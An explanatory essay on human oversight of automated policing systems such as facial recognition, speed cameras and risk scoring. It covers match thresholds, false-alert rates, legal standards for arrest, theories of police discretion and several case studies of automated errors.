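# Human Oversight of Automated Policing: Unanticipated Cases, Reasons and Accountability

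## What do automated policing systems decide, and where do people come in?

Automated policing is the use of software to do part of the work of finding, checking, assessing or penalising people. The software may compare a face in a crowd with photographs of wanted people, read a number plate, pick out a noise that sounds like a gunshot, or estimate how likely a victim of domestic abuse is to be harmed again. Usually its output is an alert, a signal to police that something may need action, and an officer decides what happens next. A decision pipeline is the whole chain of automated and human steps from data to police action. At the earlier steps, the software selects the few people, out of thousands or millions, whom an officer will look at. Governments and police forces tend to describe the software as an aid and the officer as the one who decides, which is accurate only for the last step.

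### The main kinds of system

Facial recognition suggests who someone might be. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, describes three forms in its guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025). Live facial recognition compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a watchlist of people the police or the courts want to find. Retrospective facial recognition searches stored photographs for a face from an image of a past event, such as a CCTV still. With operator-initiated facial recognition, an officer photographs someone who cannot or will not give a name and checks the picture on a phone app. In all three, an officer decides whether to approach, investigate or arrest.

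A number-plate reader identifies a vehicle, not its driver. Cameras photograph passing plates, software turns each picture into text, and a computer checks the text against lists, such as lists of stolen cars. A match alerts officers, who decide whether to stop the car.

Gunshot and weapon detectors identify an event or an object. A gunshot detector is a network of microphones whose software classifies a bang and locates its source by comparing when the sound reached each microphone. A weapon detector looks for the outline of a gun in camera footage, or for a suspicious object on people walking through a scanner. Either can raise an alert automatically, though some suppliers have a person check the recording or image first. Police or guards then go and look.

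Other software searches for belongings or draws inferences from how someone moves. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) includes an example of each. In the first, software searches hundreds of hours of footage for a jacket of a particular colour and style. In the second, cameras at a known suicide spot alert a police station when someone paces there repeatedly.

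Risk-scoring programs use past records to estimate how likely a person is to offend, or to become a victim again. In most schemes the score triggers no action by itself, but it can influence who gets a visit or a referral. Call-handling assistants transcribe the call, suggest the next question, propose a priority or write up the log, and a call handler accepts or changes the result. Some deal with routine enquiries with no human on the line. The industry body techUK drew on public case studies and procurement records for *Demystifying the adoption of AI in police forces across England & Wales* (2025), which found forces using domestic-abuse risk tools and automated redaction, which blanks out personal details in documents. As of November 2025, it found no confirmed operational use of generative AI, the kind of software that writes text.

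Traffic-enforcement cameras measure a car's speed or photograph a driver holding a phone, then start the process that ends in a fine. Of the automated policing systems, they come closest to acting alone, because in some countries a penalty notice can go out before anyone has looked at the picture. The driver can object only afterwards.

Police drones and robots carry cameras and sensors to a scene. A person either controls them remotely or watches as they follow a programmed route. Software can identify faces, licence plates or objects in their footage. The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, plans to use more drones, according to AFP's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026).

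### How widely police use them

Good totals are scarce for systems other than facial recognition, and a techUK survey found a lack of national figures on adoption. It also found that every force in England and Wales uses number-plate recognition, while machine-learning tools that support decisions are concentrated in certain forces.

Face searches are easier to count. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports 4.6 million faces scanned live across England and Wales in 2024, and 252,798 retrospective searches. Retrospective requests now exceed 300,000 a year, according to *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, Biometric Update's report on a national police inspection. Two forces made over 25,000 requests in the year to March 2026, while several made fewer than a thousand.

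POST reported that 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using live facial recognition by March 2026. The Home Office plans to buy 40 more camera vans to extend the technology to every force. The Metropolitan Police scanned more than 3 million faces in the twelve months to September 2025. Its watchlist holds about 17,000 people, and the force credits the technology with about 2,500 arrests since the start of 2024, according to Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026). The force is also moving from vans to cameras on lampposts, which officers monitor remotely while colleagues stand by on the street. These cameras are due in the West End and Soho at the end of 2026, with further expansion across London from 2027, according to Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion*.

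Two London trials of similar size had very different results, which suggests that the number of faces scanned is a poor guide to what police gain by scanning them. Fixed cameras in Croydon, which police chose partly for its high crime, scanned 470,000 faces over 24 operations. Police made 173 arrests and recorded one false alert, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. London's rail police scanned more than 500,000 faces in a trial that cost £320,000. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reported one false match and no arrests directly from the technology.

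### Scores, thresholds and false alerts

Face-matching software turns each face into a numerical template and scores how alike two templates are, commonly between 0 and 1. If the score is above a set threshold, the system reports a match or raises an alert. A match therefore means that the two faces are similar enough that they might belong to the same person, and a human still has to judge whether they do.

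Somebody has to choose the threshold, and a lower one misses fewer of the right people but produces more false matches. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the software that searches the Police National Database, the UK's shared store of police intelligence. The test searched a set of about 180,000 photographs, both for people who were pictured in it and for people who were not. At a threshold of 0.9, the software found the right person in 91.9% of the searches for people in the set, and it never offered a stranger in the other searches. At 0.7, it found the right person 99.8% of the time, but it also offered at least one stranger in 32.6% of the searches for people who were not in the set. The test images were generally of good quality, unlike much CCTV footage.

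Thresholds for different products cannot be compared, because each algorithm has its own scale. POST reports a threshold of 0.6 for some live systems, which could be stricter or laxer than 0.8 on the national database.

In live use, a false alert is one that points to the wrong person. POST records 10 false alerts among the 2,077 from the Metropolitan Police's system in 2024–25. Fewer than half of the other 2,067 alerts led to an arrest (962). Police may have no grounds to arrest someone the system has identified correctly. In a case Reuters described in Victoria, central London, the system alerted an officer in a control van, and colleagues approached a man, questioned him briefly and let him go. Police later said the alert concerned court restrictions on him, not an arrest warrant.

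### One face search, from CCTV still to arrest

The Police National Database holds about 19 million searchable custody images, which are photographs police took of people in detention, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's tests. POST puts the figure at over 16.5 million. Suppose a shop's camera has recorded the face of a man robbing the till, and police search these images for him.

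1. An investigator sends the still to an operator with training in face searches. A human can stop the process here simply by not asking for a search, and pursuing the case by other means.
2. The operator runs the search. The software scores the face against the stored photographs and returns a ranked list of candidates. Two settings shape the list: its maximum length and the threshold. The National Physical Laboratory assumed a maximum of 200 candidates for its test and noted that real lists may be shorter. No person judges the individual comparisons at this step. If police apply no threshold, the list has a top candidate even when the robber's photograph is not in the database, and in that case every candidate is the wrong man.
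3. The operator compares the candidates with the still by eye. Rejecting them all ends this line of enquiry.
4. If the operator confirms one, an investigating officer repeats the comparison and looks for corroboration, meaning evidence that connects the man to the robbery independently of the face search. A witness might know him, or his phone might have been near the shop. The Home Office classes search results as intelligence and not as evidence, and requires this further work before police act. An officer who finds nothing should stop. Not all of them know the rule, as inspectors report in HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*.
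5. An officer decides whether there are grounds for an arrest, and can still decide that there are not.
6. Police arrest the man, or ask him to come in for an interview. This is the first point at which he can speak.

The Home Office's published accounts of the process describe no step before the arrest at which anyone hears from the suspect. By then, at least two people have studied his face. If he was at work in another city that day, or has a brother who looks like him, the police will have taken this into account only if an investigator looked for it. A custody officer or a prosecutor can still end the case after the arrest, but he will already have lost some hours of his liberty. He may also not be the man in the CCTV image. A false match affects somebody whose photograph was already in the database and, as the National Physical Laboratory points out, does not directly affect the unknown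 person in the image.

With live facial recognition, the conversation can come sooner. An officer compares the camera image with the watchlist photograph and, if they seem to match, approaches the person and talks "as they would anyone else", according to *Police use of facial recognition*. The person can therefore give an explanation before any arrest, but does so on the street, moments after the alert, to an officer who already thinks this may be a particular person on the watchlist.

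### What an officer needs before an arrest

In England and Wales, an officer may arrest someone without a warrant on reasonable grounds for suspecting an offence if the arrest is also necessary, for instance to prevent injury or allow a prompt investigation. The officer must actually suspect the person and have facts that would make a sensible outsider suspect them too. The officer needs more than a hunch but does not need proof. The Home Office applies this test to live facial recognition alerts in its factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), which states that the officer on the spot must form reasonable grounds that the person is responsible for an offence and must have a justification for the arrest.

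Under American law, police can briefly stop and question a person on reasonable suspicion, but an arrest requires probable cause, which means facts that would lead a sensible person to believe, not merely suspect, that this individual committed a crime. Reasonable suspicion can support an arrest in London but only a short stop in Chicago. In both places, the test concerns the officer's grounds, and a similarity score is at most one of the facts behind them.

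### Three positions for a person

The phrase "human in the loop" covers quite different jobs. One is to approve each decision before anything happens. The database operator does this, as does the officer who checks a live alert before anyone approaches a passer-by. The Home Office plans the same arrangement for a new national face-matching service, according to its *Summary* (2025) of tests on the replacement software. On this basis, the Home Office states in its factsheet that facial recognition "is not automated decision making". That is true of the decision to arrest, but much less true of narrowing 19 million photographs to a short list, because the operator can reject the people on the list but has no practical way to see who is missing from it.

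A person monitoring an automated system lets it run and steps in if something looks wrong. Examples include a pilot watching a drone fly a programmed route and a supervisor listening to an automated call assistant. If the monitor hesitates, the system goes ahead with the action, which it could not do if it needed a person's approval first.

Someone may instead review the system's overall performance, usually after the event. Laboratories do this when they test the software, and so do auditors, who must examine 1% of each force's search records, according to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*. Their reviews come too late to help someone already arrested, but they can change all later searches. In 2024 the National Physical Laboratory found that the database's software, at the threshold then in force, returned more false matches for some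 demographic groups. Police chiefs raised the threshold, and both false and successful matches fell. In November 2024 the National Police Chiefs' Council told chief constables of the change. Later that month, according to Biometric Update, it lowered the threshold again after feedback from officers.

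## Why does it matter that police can be reasoned with?

A man arrested after a facial recognition search may have a good explanation, but the usual procedure gives him no chance to offer it until he is in custody. This matters less if officers mostly apply clear rules to clear facts, because explanations will then seldom change the result and software could do much of the job. But if officers mostly deal with situations that nobody planned for, the person in front of them often knows something they need to know.

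Egon Bittner, an American sociologist who studied patrol officers in the 1960s, thought unplanned situations were central to police work. People call the police about burglaries, but also about a brawl at a wedding, a confused old man walking along a main road or a neighbour who is threatening to jump. In *The Functions of the Police in Modern Society* (1970), Bittner argued that such calls have the same features whether or not a crime is involved: something is going wrong, somebody has to deal with it now, and doing so may require force. Because nobody can list these situations beforehand, he considered the officer's grasp of the particular situation more central to the role than enforcing the criminal law.

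Later descriptions of patrol work support Bittner on the facts. In *The Consequences of Automating and Deskilling the Police*, Joh (2019), an American law professor, writes that an average shift involves directing traffic, attending accidents, settling quarrels without using the law and dealing with people who are homeless or mentally ill. Yet Joh also sees many police tasks as natural candidates for automation, including traffic tickets, paperwork and driving arrested people to the station. The two views are compatible because dull work is not always predictable. The form an officer fills in after a collision is much the same each time, but the argument between the two drivers varies. Bittner's account is a strong reason to want a person at the collision, but a weaker reason to want one issuing speeding fines, which don't require anyone to use force or settle anything on the spot.

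### Rules and the cases they miss

Even a fine depends on a rule, and the wording of a rule cannot settle every case. The English legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart called this the open texture of rules in *The Concept of Law* (1961). His example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart argued that the people who make a rule cannot foresee every combination of facts, and that they have not decided what they would want in the cases they did not foresee. When such a case arises, someone has to decide whether the rule applies.

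In 1958 Lon Fuller, an American critic of Hart, added a harder example, in which a group of citizens wants to put a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it is doubtful whether a ban meant to keep the park quiet and safe should apply to it. Fuller's example may be more useful for policing than Hart's. A speed limit has almost no vagueness, since 41 is more than 40, but there are many occasions when applying it makes little sense.

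*Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a driver rushing someone to hospital. Many criminal laws allow a defence of necessity, which excuses a person who broke the law to prevent a greater harm than the law was meant to prevent. A designer could write some exceptions into the software, perhaps for ambulances, but has to think of them all before the system is switched on, whereas an officer can recognise an exception when it arises.

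Automation changes who makes this kind of choice and when. Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, Dutch scholars of public administration, described the change in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), using student grants and traffic fines as examples. Officials once met members of the public and decided their cases. Later, officials worked at screens, and software increasingly steered their decisions. In the most automated agencies, the computer handles ordinary cases from start to finish, while staff build the system, manage it or answer questions from the public. Discretion has passed to the designers, who exercise it once for everybody, usually out of public view, when they turn a statute into code. Officials in a suburb of Prague, for instance, sent speeding tickets only to drivers at least 14 km/h over the limit, a margin they chose internally and never announced.

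### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

An experiment reported in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013) gives some idea of how much designers decide. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues asked 52 programmers to automate the enforcement of speed limits, which seem to be among the easiest laws to automate. Speeding is commonly a strict-liability offence, meaning that the driver's knowledge and intentions are irrelevant to guilt, so a program only has to compare the car's speed with the limit.

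The programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). They had two weeks, and each received the speeds that a Toyota Prius's on-board computer had recorded on a real commute of about an hour, along with realistic speed limits that the researchers had compiled by hand. One group had to implement the letter of the law, another had to implement its intent, and a third worked from a detailed written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked.

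All the programs analyzed the same drive, but they issued very different numbers of tickets. *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog, reports that some issued none, while another issued one for every sensor reading above the limit. Hartzog and colleagues later wrote that the one-hour trip could have produced more than 500 tickets. A driver on the same route would pass at most two police cars on a given day, and often none.

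Most of the disagreement was about what to count. An officer with a speed gun takes one reading per car, but the Prius produced a continuous stream of readings. The student programmers had to decide whether a long stretch above the limit was one offence or hundreds, whether its length made it more serious, and whether to ignore small excesses. Practical Ethics reports that hills pushed the car over the limit even with the cruise control set exactly to it, which is a fair argument for some tolerance, but no statute specified how much. The researchers later asked the students whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. All said no except one, who said yes if she could build in a secret exemption for herself, according to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013).

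The experiment has limits. Some of the spread must come from the instructions, since enforcing the letter of a speed limit should produce different numbers from enforcing its intent. The programmers were students without legal training, and they all worked on a single commute. No driver offered an explanation, so the results cannot show what is lost when nobody listens. They do support Bovens and Zouridis's claim that designers make substantive decisions, even for a rule that seems to leave nothing to decide.

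Adding lawyers may not be enough to fix this. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) gave fifteen teams part of the US Bankruptcy Code and asked them to build a tool that would tell users how the law applied to them. Nine teams had only computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an upper-level law student. Even the mixed teams mostly produced tools that gave wrong legal advice and presented the law as stricter than it is, and the participants did not notice. The participants were again students on a short task, and they worked on bankruptcy law rather than policing. Still, errors toward strictness are worrying for anyone who has to contest the output of such a tool.

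*Inside Baseball* (2026), a study of the technology that calls balls and strikes, finds a deliberate gap between a clear rule and its automated enforcement. It also collects reasons other scholars have given for not enforcing every law perfectly: some disobedience is productive, emergencies need human judgment, and ordinary social and economic life depends on some routine rule-breaking. Hartzog and colleagues add that legislators wrote many laws assuming that enforcement would be expensive and officers would overlook some violations. If so, a camera that catches everyone makes the law harsher even though no legislator voted for that change.

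### Being heard

People care about how police reach a decision as well as whether it is right, and research on procedural justice tries to measure how much. Procedural justice means fairness in how an authority treats people, as distinct from fairness in the result. It has four parts: voice (the chance to give one's side before the decision), neutrality, respect, and signs that the authority's motives are trustworthy. According to Joh's summary of the findings, people who see the police as legitimate are more likely to obey the law and cooperate, and fair treatment does more for legitimacy than a favourable result such as escaping a ticket.

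Much of that evidence comes from surveys, where it is hard to tell whether fair treatment produces trust or trusting people report fairer treatment. *Reforming the police through procedural justice training* (2022), by David Weisburd and colleagues, reports a randomised trial in Houston, Tucson and Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 120 crime hot spots, small areas where crime is concentrated, to either procedural-justice policing or standard hot-spot policing. They also randomly assigned the 28 officers who would patrol them. The officers in the procedural-justice group received five days of intensive training in the four parts of procedural justice. Observers then watched how both groups behaved on the street, and the researchers surveyed residents and examined arrests and crime records.

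The training led officers to treat people more fairly, by the observers' measures, and to make many fewer arrests. Recorded crime incidents fell by 14% relative to the standard hot spots, although calls to the police about crime showed no significant difference. Residents were less likely to think that police harassed people or used unnecessary force. But their ratings of procedural justice and police legitimacy, the attitudes the theory most directly predicts would improve, did not differ significantly between the two kinds of area.

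The trial is useful but indirect evidence about automation, because it compared humans with other humans. It suggests that officers can listen more and arrest less without crime going up, at least in these places and over this period. It cannot isolate the effect of voice, because the officers learned all four parts together. It also doesn't rule out that an officer, or a well-designed complaints page, might let people talk, thank them politely, change nothing and still leave them satisfied. That should bother supporters of voice, because a driver with a real emergency needs the explanation to be able to affect the fine.

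### The case against discretion

An officer who can let a driver off for a good reason can also do it for a bad one, such as liking the driver's accent. American officers can write a lower speed on the ticket than the one they measured, which reduces the fine, and the written speed doesn't show why one driver got the reduction and another did not. Discretion in choosing whom to stop is more troubling. Joh describes how police use minor traffic offences as a pretext to look for guns or drugs, so a stop for speeding can end in a search and an arrest. The US Supreme Court accepted such stops in *Whren v. United States* (1996), provided the officer has grounds to believe the driver broke a traffic law. Since most drivers eventually break one, an officer who wants to stop a particular person will usually find a lawful reason.

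In an earlier article, *Discretionless Policing* (2007), Joh proposed using technology to take away much of this power. If cameras and sensors enforced traffic law, officers would have fewer occasions for pretextual stops, and a machine that tickets cars at a given speed does so regardless of who is driving. *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* (Vagle, 2026) cites the article as a counterpoint to a literature that mostly warns about police technology. It also cites Joh's later work on how automation can make police less accountable. Although Hartzog and colleagues value inefficiency, they also accept that consistent automated decisions can reduce biased enforcement.

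Leniency also puts other people at risk, which defenders of discretion tend to overlook. About 39,000 people died on American roads in 2020, and by standard estimates speeding causes at least a third of fatal crashes. Other road users therefore have an interest in whether an officer lets a speeding driver off with a warning.

Joh's early argument is strongest where a machine replaces the roadside stop altogether, because a ticket sent by post gives officers no chance to search the car. It is much weaker where software detects offences and officers still choose which ones to act on. A system that could record 500 violations in an hour's drive would give officers a lawful pretext for stopping almost anyone, and their choices would matter more than before.

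Bias can also enter before any officer is involved. Somebody decides which roads get cameras and where to set the threshold, and software may make more mistakes about some groups than others, as the UK's national face-matching software did. In principle, code is easier to check and correct than an officer's instincts, because outsiders can inspect it and test it on thousands of cases, and one correction changes every later decision. But outsiders need access to the code, and they can't examine a margin that officials keep secret, like the one in Prague, any more than they can examine an officer's instincts.

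The two sides are partly talking about different powers. The objection to pretext is about the power to pick someone out and start an encounter, while the argument from unforeseen cases is about the power to make an exception once it has started. A police force could use machines to restrict the first power and still leave officers or reviewers free to drop a case for good reason. Similarly, Hartzog and colleagues propose that whoever automates one stage of enforcement should preserve human judgment at another, for example by having a person review flagged cases or hear appeals.

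That division would not remove bias completely. Someone who hears explanations may believe a well-dressed doctor more readily than a teenager in an old car, and leniency would then go to people who were already doing well. Written reasons would help because a supervisor could compare the excuses that were accepted with those that were rejected. The evidence so far supports limiting discretion and recording its use rather than removing it, because without it a driver with a real emergency would have no one to appeal to.

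### A working definition

Reasoning with a decision process requires more than speaking to a human during it. Vagle describes a Tennessee woman whom police jailed for five months after a face match, although she had proof she was in another state at the time of the crime. Humans were involved at every stage of that process. A process can be reasoned with if it meets five conditions.

1. It can notice that a case is unusual. Somebody, or some part of the system, can tell that the facts do not fit the situation the rule was written for.
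2. It can take in what the person says. This requires a way to give an explanation in one's own words, and the ability to understand it and check it.
3. It can change the outcome. The explanation arrives while there is still something to stop or reverse, and it can actually make a difference.
4. It can give reasons. The person learns why the explanation succeeded or failed, in enough detail to dispute the answer.
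5. It has the authority to do these things. A help-desk worker may understand the problem perfectly and have no power to cancel the fine.

An officer who listens, checks and gives a sound reason for refusing has met the definition, even though the person does not get their way. A police robot that met all five conditions would also qualify, because the definition does not require a human at every point.

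Suppose a father is driving at 50 in a 30 zone at two in the morning because his daughter is struggling to breathe in the back seat. A patrol officer pulls him over. The officer can see the girl and hear her breathing, so the case looks unusual before the father says anything. He explains, and the officer can ask which hospital he is heading for. The officer can let him go, call an ambulance or drive ahead with the siren on, and can tell him why. In most places an officer also has the authority to give a warning instead of a ticket. The officer can therefore meet all five conditions, though a tired or hostile one may fail any of them, and the stop delays the girl by a minute or two.

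Now suppose he passes a speed camera instead. The camera records his speed and number plate, the software looks up the registered owner, and a ticket goes out by post. If a person checks the picture, it is probably to confirm the plate, and a photograph of the car is unlikely to show a sick child. The automated steps therefore detect nothing unusual. They can't take in an explanation or change the result because of one, and the only reason on the ticket is the speed. Nobody has given them authority to excuse him either.

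The father can give his reasons when he appeals. If he can send in the hospital record, and the person who reads it may cancel the ticket and must explain a refusal, then the process as a whole can be reasoned with, even though the camera cannot. Much depends on how hard it is to reach that person. Hartzog and colleagues point out that when an efficient system has a slow appeals procedure, drivers must spend their own time contesting what a machine did at almost no cost. The law professor Harry Surden drew a similar lesson from automated copyright takedowns at the 2013 conference where Hartzog and Conti presented the programming experiment. Robohub reports him as saying that appealing a notice should be as easy as issuing one.

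In one respect the family was better off with the camera, because it did not delay them on the way to the hospital. A late hearing is tolerable for a fine, which the authorities can cancel or refund. It is a poor substitute for an earlier one when an alert leads to an arrest, because an appeal cannot undo the time a person has spent in a cell.

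## Why do automated systems fail on cases nobody anticipated?

There are four common reasons why automated systems fail on unanticipated cases, which are situations that their designers, data or rules did not provide for. First, the system may lack relevant context. A speed camera can correctly measure the speed of a father driving his sick child to hospital, but he is fined because the camera has no data about the child. Second, the true answer may not be among the options, as when police search a database for a robber whose photograph it does not contain. Third, software that learns from examples may receive an input unlike any of them. Fourth, a programmer who turns a rule into code may leave out an exception.

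These causes need different remedies. More training examples will not help a system identify a robber who is not in its database, and a better-drafted rule will not help if nobody records the fact it depends on. A single mistake can also have more than one cause, which makes it easy to fix the wrong thing.

### A face on a bus and an empty hand

In 2018 the Chinese city of Ningbo used cameras to catch jaywalkers at a crossing and a public screen for "naming and shaming" them (Shen, *Facial recognition camera catches top businesswoman "jaywalking"*). On 21 November the screen showed Dong Mingzhu, chair of the appliance maker Gree Electric, who had not crossed the road. The camera had photographed her face in an advertisement on the side of a bus (Tang, *AI Mistakes Bus-Side Ad for Famous CEO, Charges Her With Jaywalking*, 2018). The screen also displayed her government ID and the wrong surname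 (Engadget, *Chinese facial recognition confuses bus ad with jaywalker*, 2018). Members of the public noticed the mistake and posted pictures of it on Weibo, a Chinese social network (Identity Week, *Chinese state facial recognition wrongly shames businesswoman*). The traffic police deleted the record and said they had upgraded the system to reduce false recognitions.

Fewer false recognitions would probably not have helped, because the software had identified the woman in the picture correctly, apart from her surname. The mistake came next, when the system treated a face on the crossing during a red light as the face of somebody walking there. That assumption fails when a bus with a face on its side drives through, and apparently nobody had written an exception for buses. A designer could add one, for instance by requiring the system to detect a body that moves separately from any vehicle.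 The system may also have had a component for telling live faces from printed ones, but with no moving advertisements among its training examples.

A Dutch driver, Tim Hansen, received a €380 fine in November 2023 for holding a phone while driving. Dutch police cameras photograph drivers through the windscreen, software picks out the pictures that seem to show a phone, and a person checks those before a fine goes out. Hansen looked up his photograph and saw himself scratching his head with an empty hand. Hansen, who works with algorithms, suggested in an online account that the software had been trained on too few pictures of drivers with an empty hand beside the head. If he is right, his photograph differed from the training data in the one detail that mattered, the empty hand. A similar mismatch may explain why a weapon detector in Baltimore County flagged a student's packet of crisps as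 a gun.

By Hansen's account, a human reviewer looked at the photograph and confirmed the software's mistaken finding. Hansen, who knew what he had been doing, could see that his hand was empty, but a reviewer looking for a phone evidently could not. Missing context probably contributed, because a still photograph records only an instant. A few seconds of video would have shown his fingers moving through his hair. A reviewer who looks at the same photograph again can correct a misreading of it, but cannot recover that missing context.

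### When the culprit is not in the database

Police may search a database of N faces for a robber whose photograph is not in it. If the software wrongly matches two different people in a fraction f of comparisons, the search will produce N × f false matches on average.

If police search a database of N = 1,000,000 faces for someone who is not in it, using software with a false-match rate of f = 1/1,000,000 per comparison, the search will produce N × f = 1 innocent candidate on average. Some searches will produce none and others two or three. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false match would be 1 − (1 − f)^N, or about 63%.

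An investigator may mistake "one in a million" for the chance that a match is wrong. Suppose the police run 100 such searches, the robber is in the database half the time, and the software always finds him when he is. The searches produce 50 correct matches and about 100 false ones, since a search can return a lookalike whether or not it also returns the robber. About two in three matches are wrong, even though the software has performed as advertised.

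An earlier National Physical Laboratory test of the live facial recognition software that two British police forces use also found that false matches increase with watchlist size. Computer Weekly reported that the system would falsely match about one passer-by in 60,000 with a watchlist of 1,000 images, and about one in 6,000 with 10,000 images. Both figures imply roughly one error per 60 million comparisons, so the error rate per passer-by rises tenfold because the system compares each face with ten times as many images.

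Real systems do not always follow the formula. Some suppliers adjust their scores to the size of the database, and false matches are not spread evenly, because people resemble their relatives and others of the same age, sex and ethnicity more than they resemble strangers in general. The volunteers in the National Physical Laboratory's later test of the UK's national database software happened to include a pair of identical twins. The software never mistook one for the other, but when it compared them directly, the scores fell in the range typical of two photographs of one person. The laboratory left those comparisons out of its calculation of false matches. A man whose identical twin has a police record could be falsely matched at almost any useful threshold.

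### Errors per face and errors per alert

Live facial recognition repeats this search for every passer-by, and hardly any of them are on the watchlist. Police in Western Australia tried it for five months in 2026. Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* reports final figures of 1,380,882 faces scanned and 292 alerts, 9 of them incorrect.

The force divides the nine errors by the number of faces and reports an error rate of 0.00065%, or about one in 153,000. Dividing them by the number of alerts gives 3.1%, or about one in 32. Both rates are correct, but the first estimates how likely the cameras are to flag a passer-by by mistake, and the second estimates how likely an alert sent to an officer is to be wrong. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* gives interim figures, when the cameras had scanned more than 905,000 faces and raised 209 alerts,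 8 of them wrong. Those figures give error rates of 0.0009% per face and 3.8% per alert.

The two rates differ so much because only about one face in 4,700 triggered an alert. The rate per alert also depends on how many people on the watchlist walk past. If nobody on the watchlist had walked past, the cameras would still have raised roughly nine false alerts. The error rate per face would have stayed the same, but every alert would have been wrong. The same effect may have occurred, to a lesser degree, at the Perth Royal Show, an agricultural fair where the system scanned 223,749 faces and raised only 15 alerts. At the trial's average error rate per face, one or two of those alerts would have been false, or about one in ten. An officer at the fair therefore had reason to trust an alert less than an officer elsewhere did.

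London's results show how much the two measures can differ. The Metropolitan Police's false-alert rate per face in 2024–25 was 0.0003%, according to POST, about half of Western Australia's. Its rate per alert was 0.5%, about a sixth of Western Australia's. London's cameras raised more alerts per face, and nearly all of the additional alerts were correct.

The false alert rate per comparison is much lower. Western Australia's watchlist held about 4,000 people, according to Biometric Update's *Western Australia's LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation*. If the list stayed roughly that size, the system made about 5.5 billion comparisons, with one false alert for every 600 million. Engineers usually use "false match rate" only for this rate per comparison. Biometric Update's *Western Australia live facial recognition trial results* applies the term to the force's figure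 of 0.00065%, which is about 4,000 times higher.

Bill Rowlings of Civil Liberties Australia, a critic of the trial, argues that the true error rate will emerge only when the courts have heard the cases of the 122 people arrested, according to Infobae's *En medio de un debate sobre privacidad, Australia Occidental arrestó a 122* (2026). It matters whether the arrests led to convictions, but convictions are a poor test of the face matching, because a court may acquit someone whom the camera identified correctly. The police commissioner, Col Blanch, answered that officers arrested none of the nine people and that each case ended in a conversation. That is reassuring about the arrests, but less so about the force's procedure, which has officers compare the images before they approach anyone. If Blanch's account is complete, this comparison stopped none of the nine alerts.

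Small trials reveal little about errors this rare. The Home Office's table *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025*, which also covers deployments in February 2026, records no incorrect alerts among about 10,300 faces at the Welsh port of Holyhead. Software with ten times Western Australia's error rate per face would still have had an even chance of producing none. None of these figures include wanted people who walked past without triggering an alert, because police on the street have no way of knowing about them.

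### What a threshold did to the UK database

In a laboratory, researchers know who is in the database, so they can count both missed matches and false matches. To test the national database software, the National Physical Laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, with some teenage police cadets. It mixed their reference photographs with real custody images, then ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose photographs were in the set and 3,914 for volunteers whose photographs had been removed.

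With no threshold, the correct person came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. On that evidence, the software almost always finds a person who is in the database. For searches where the person was not in the database, the table gives the share that returned at least one wrong person, for everyone and for some of the groups the laboratory compared.

| Threshold | Right person found | Stranger offered: all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
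|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

When the threshold is lowered from 0.80 to 0.75, the software finds the right person in one more search out of 200 but returns false matches almost five times as often. At 0.80, it returned a false match in 9.9% of searches for Black women and 0.4% of searches for Black men. The sample included only 60 Black women, so the 9.9% figure is uncertain, but the laboratory found the difference statistically significant. Raising the threshold to 0.90 removes the false matches, but the software then finds 98% of the Asian volunteers and only 87% of the Black volunteers.

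The Home Office reports that, at the setting police use, the software returns the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the set. In the laboratory's figures, this rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. The national database is about a hundred times larger than the test set. If false matches grew in proportion, a 0.80 threshold would produce nearly three false matches per search for someone who is not in the database. This estimate is crude because the test set had equal numbers of men and women from three ethnic groups, whereas most of the people police arrest are white men, for whom false matches were rare.

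While the police chiefs' higher threshold was in force in 2024, the share of searches that produced a potential match fell from 56% to 14%, according to police documents that Wilding and Boffey describe in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. Forces complained that a once effective tactic had become much less useful. Yet in the laboratory, even raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 reduced the rate of correct matches by only seven percentage points. Most of the lost leads may have been false. Alternatively, CCTV stills may be so much worse than the laboratory's pictures that correct matches score lower and a strict threshold discards them. The National Physical Laboratory itself warned that image quality could shift the scores and that police might have to adjust the threshold. Without knowing how many of the lost leads were correct, nobody can tell whether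 the chiefs sacrificed accuracy for convenience or restored a useful tool when they lowered the threshold again.

The harm is equally hard to establish. Wilding and Boffey write that forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but Biometric Update reports that inspectors could not determine whether the software's bias had contributed to any.

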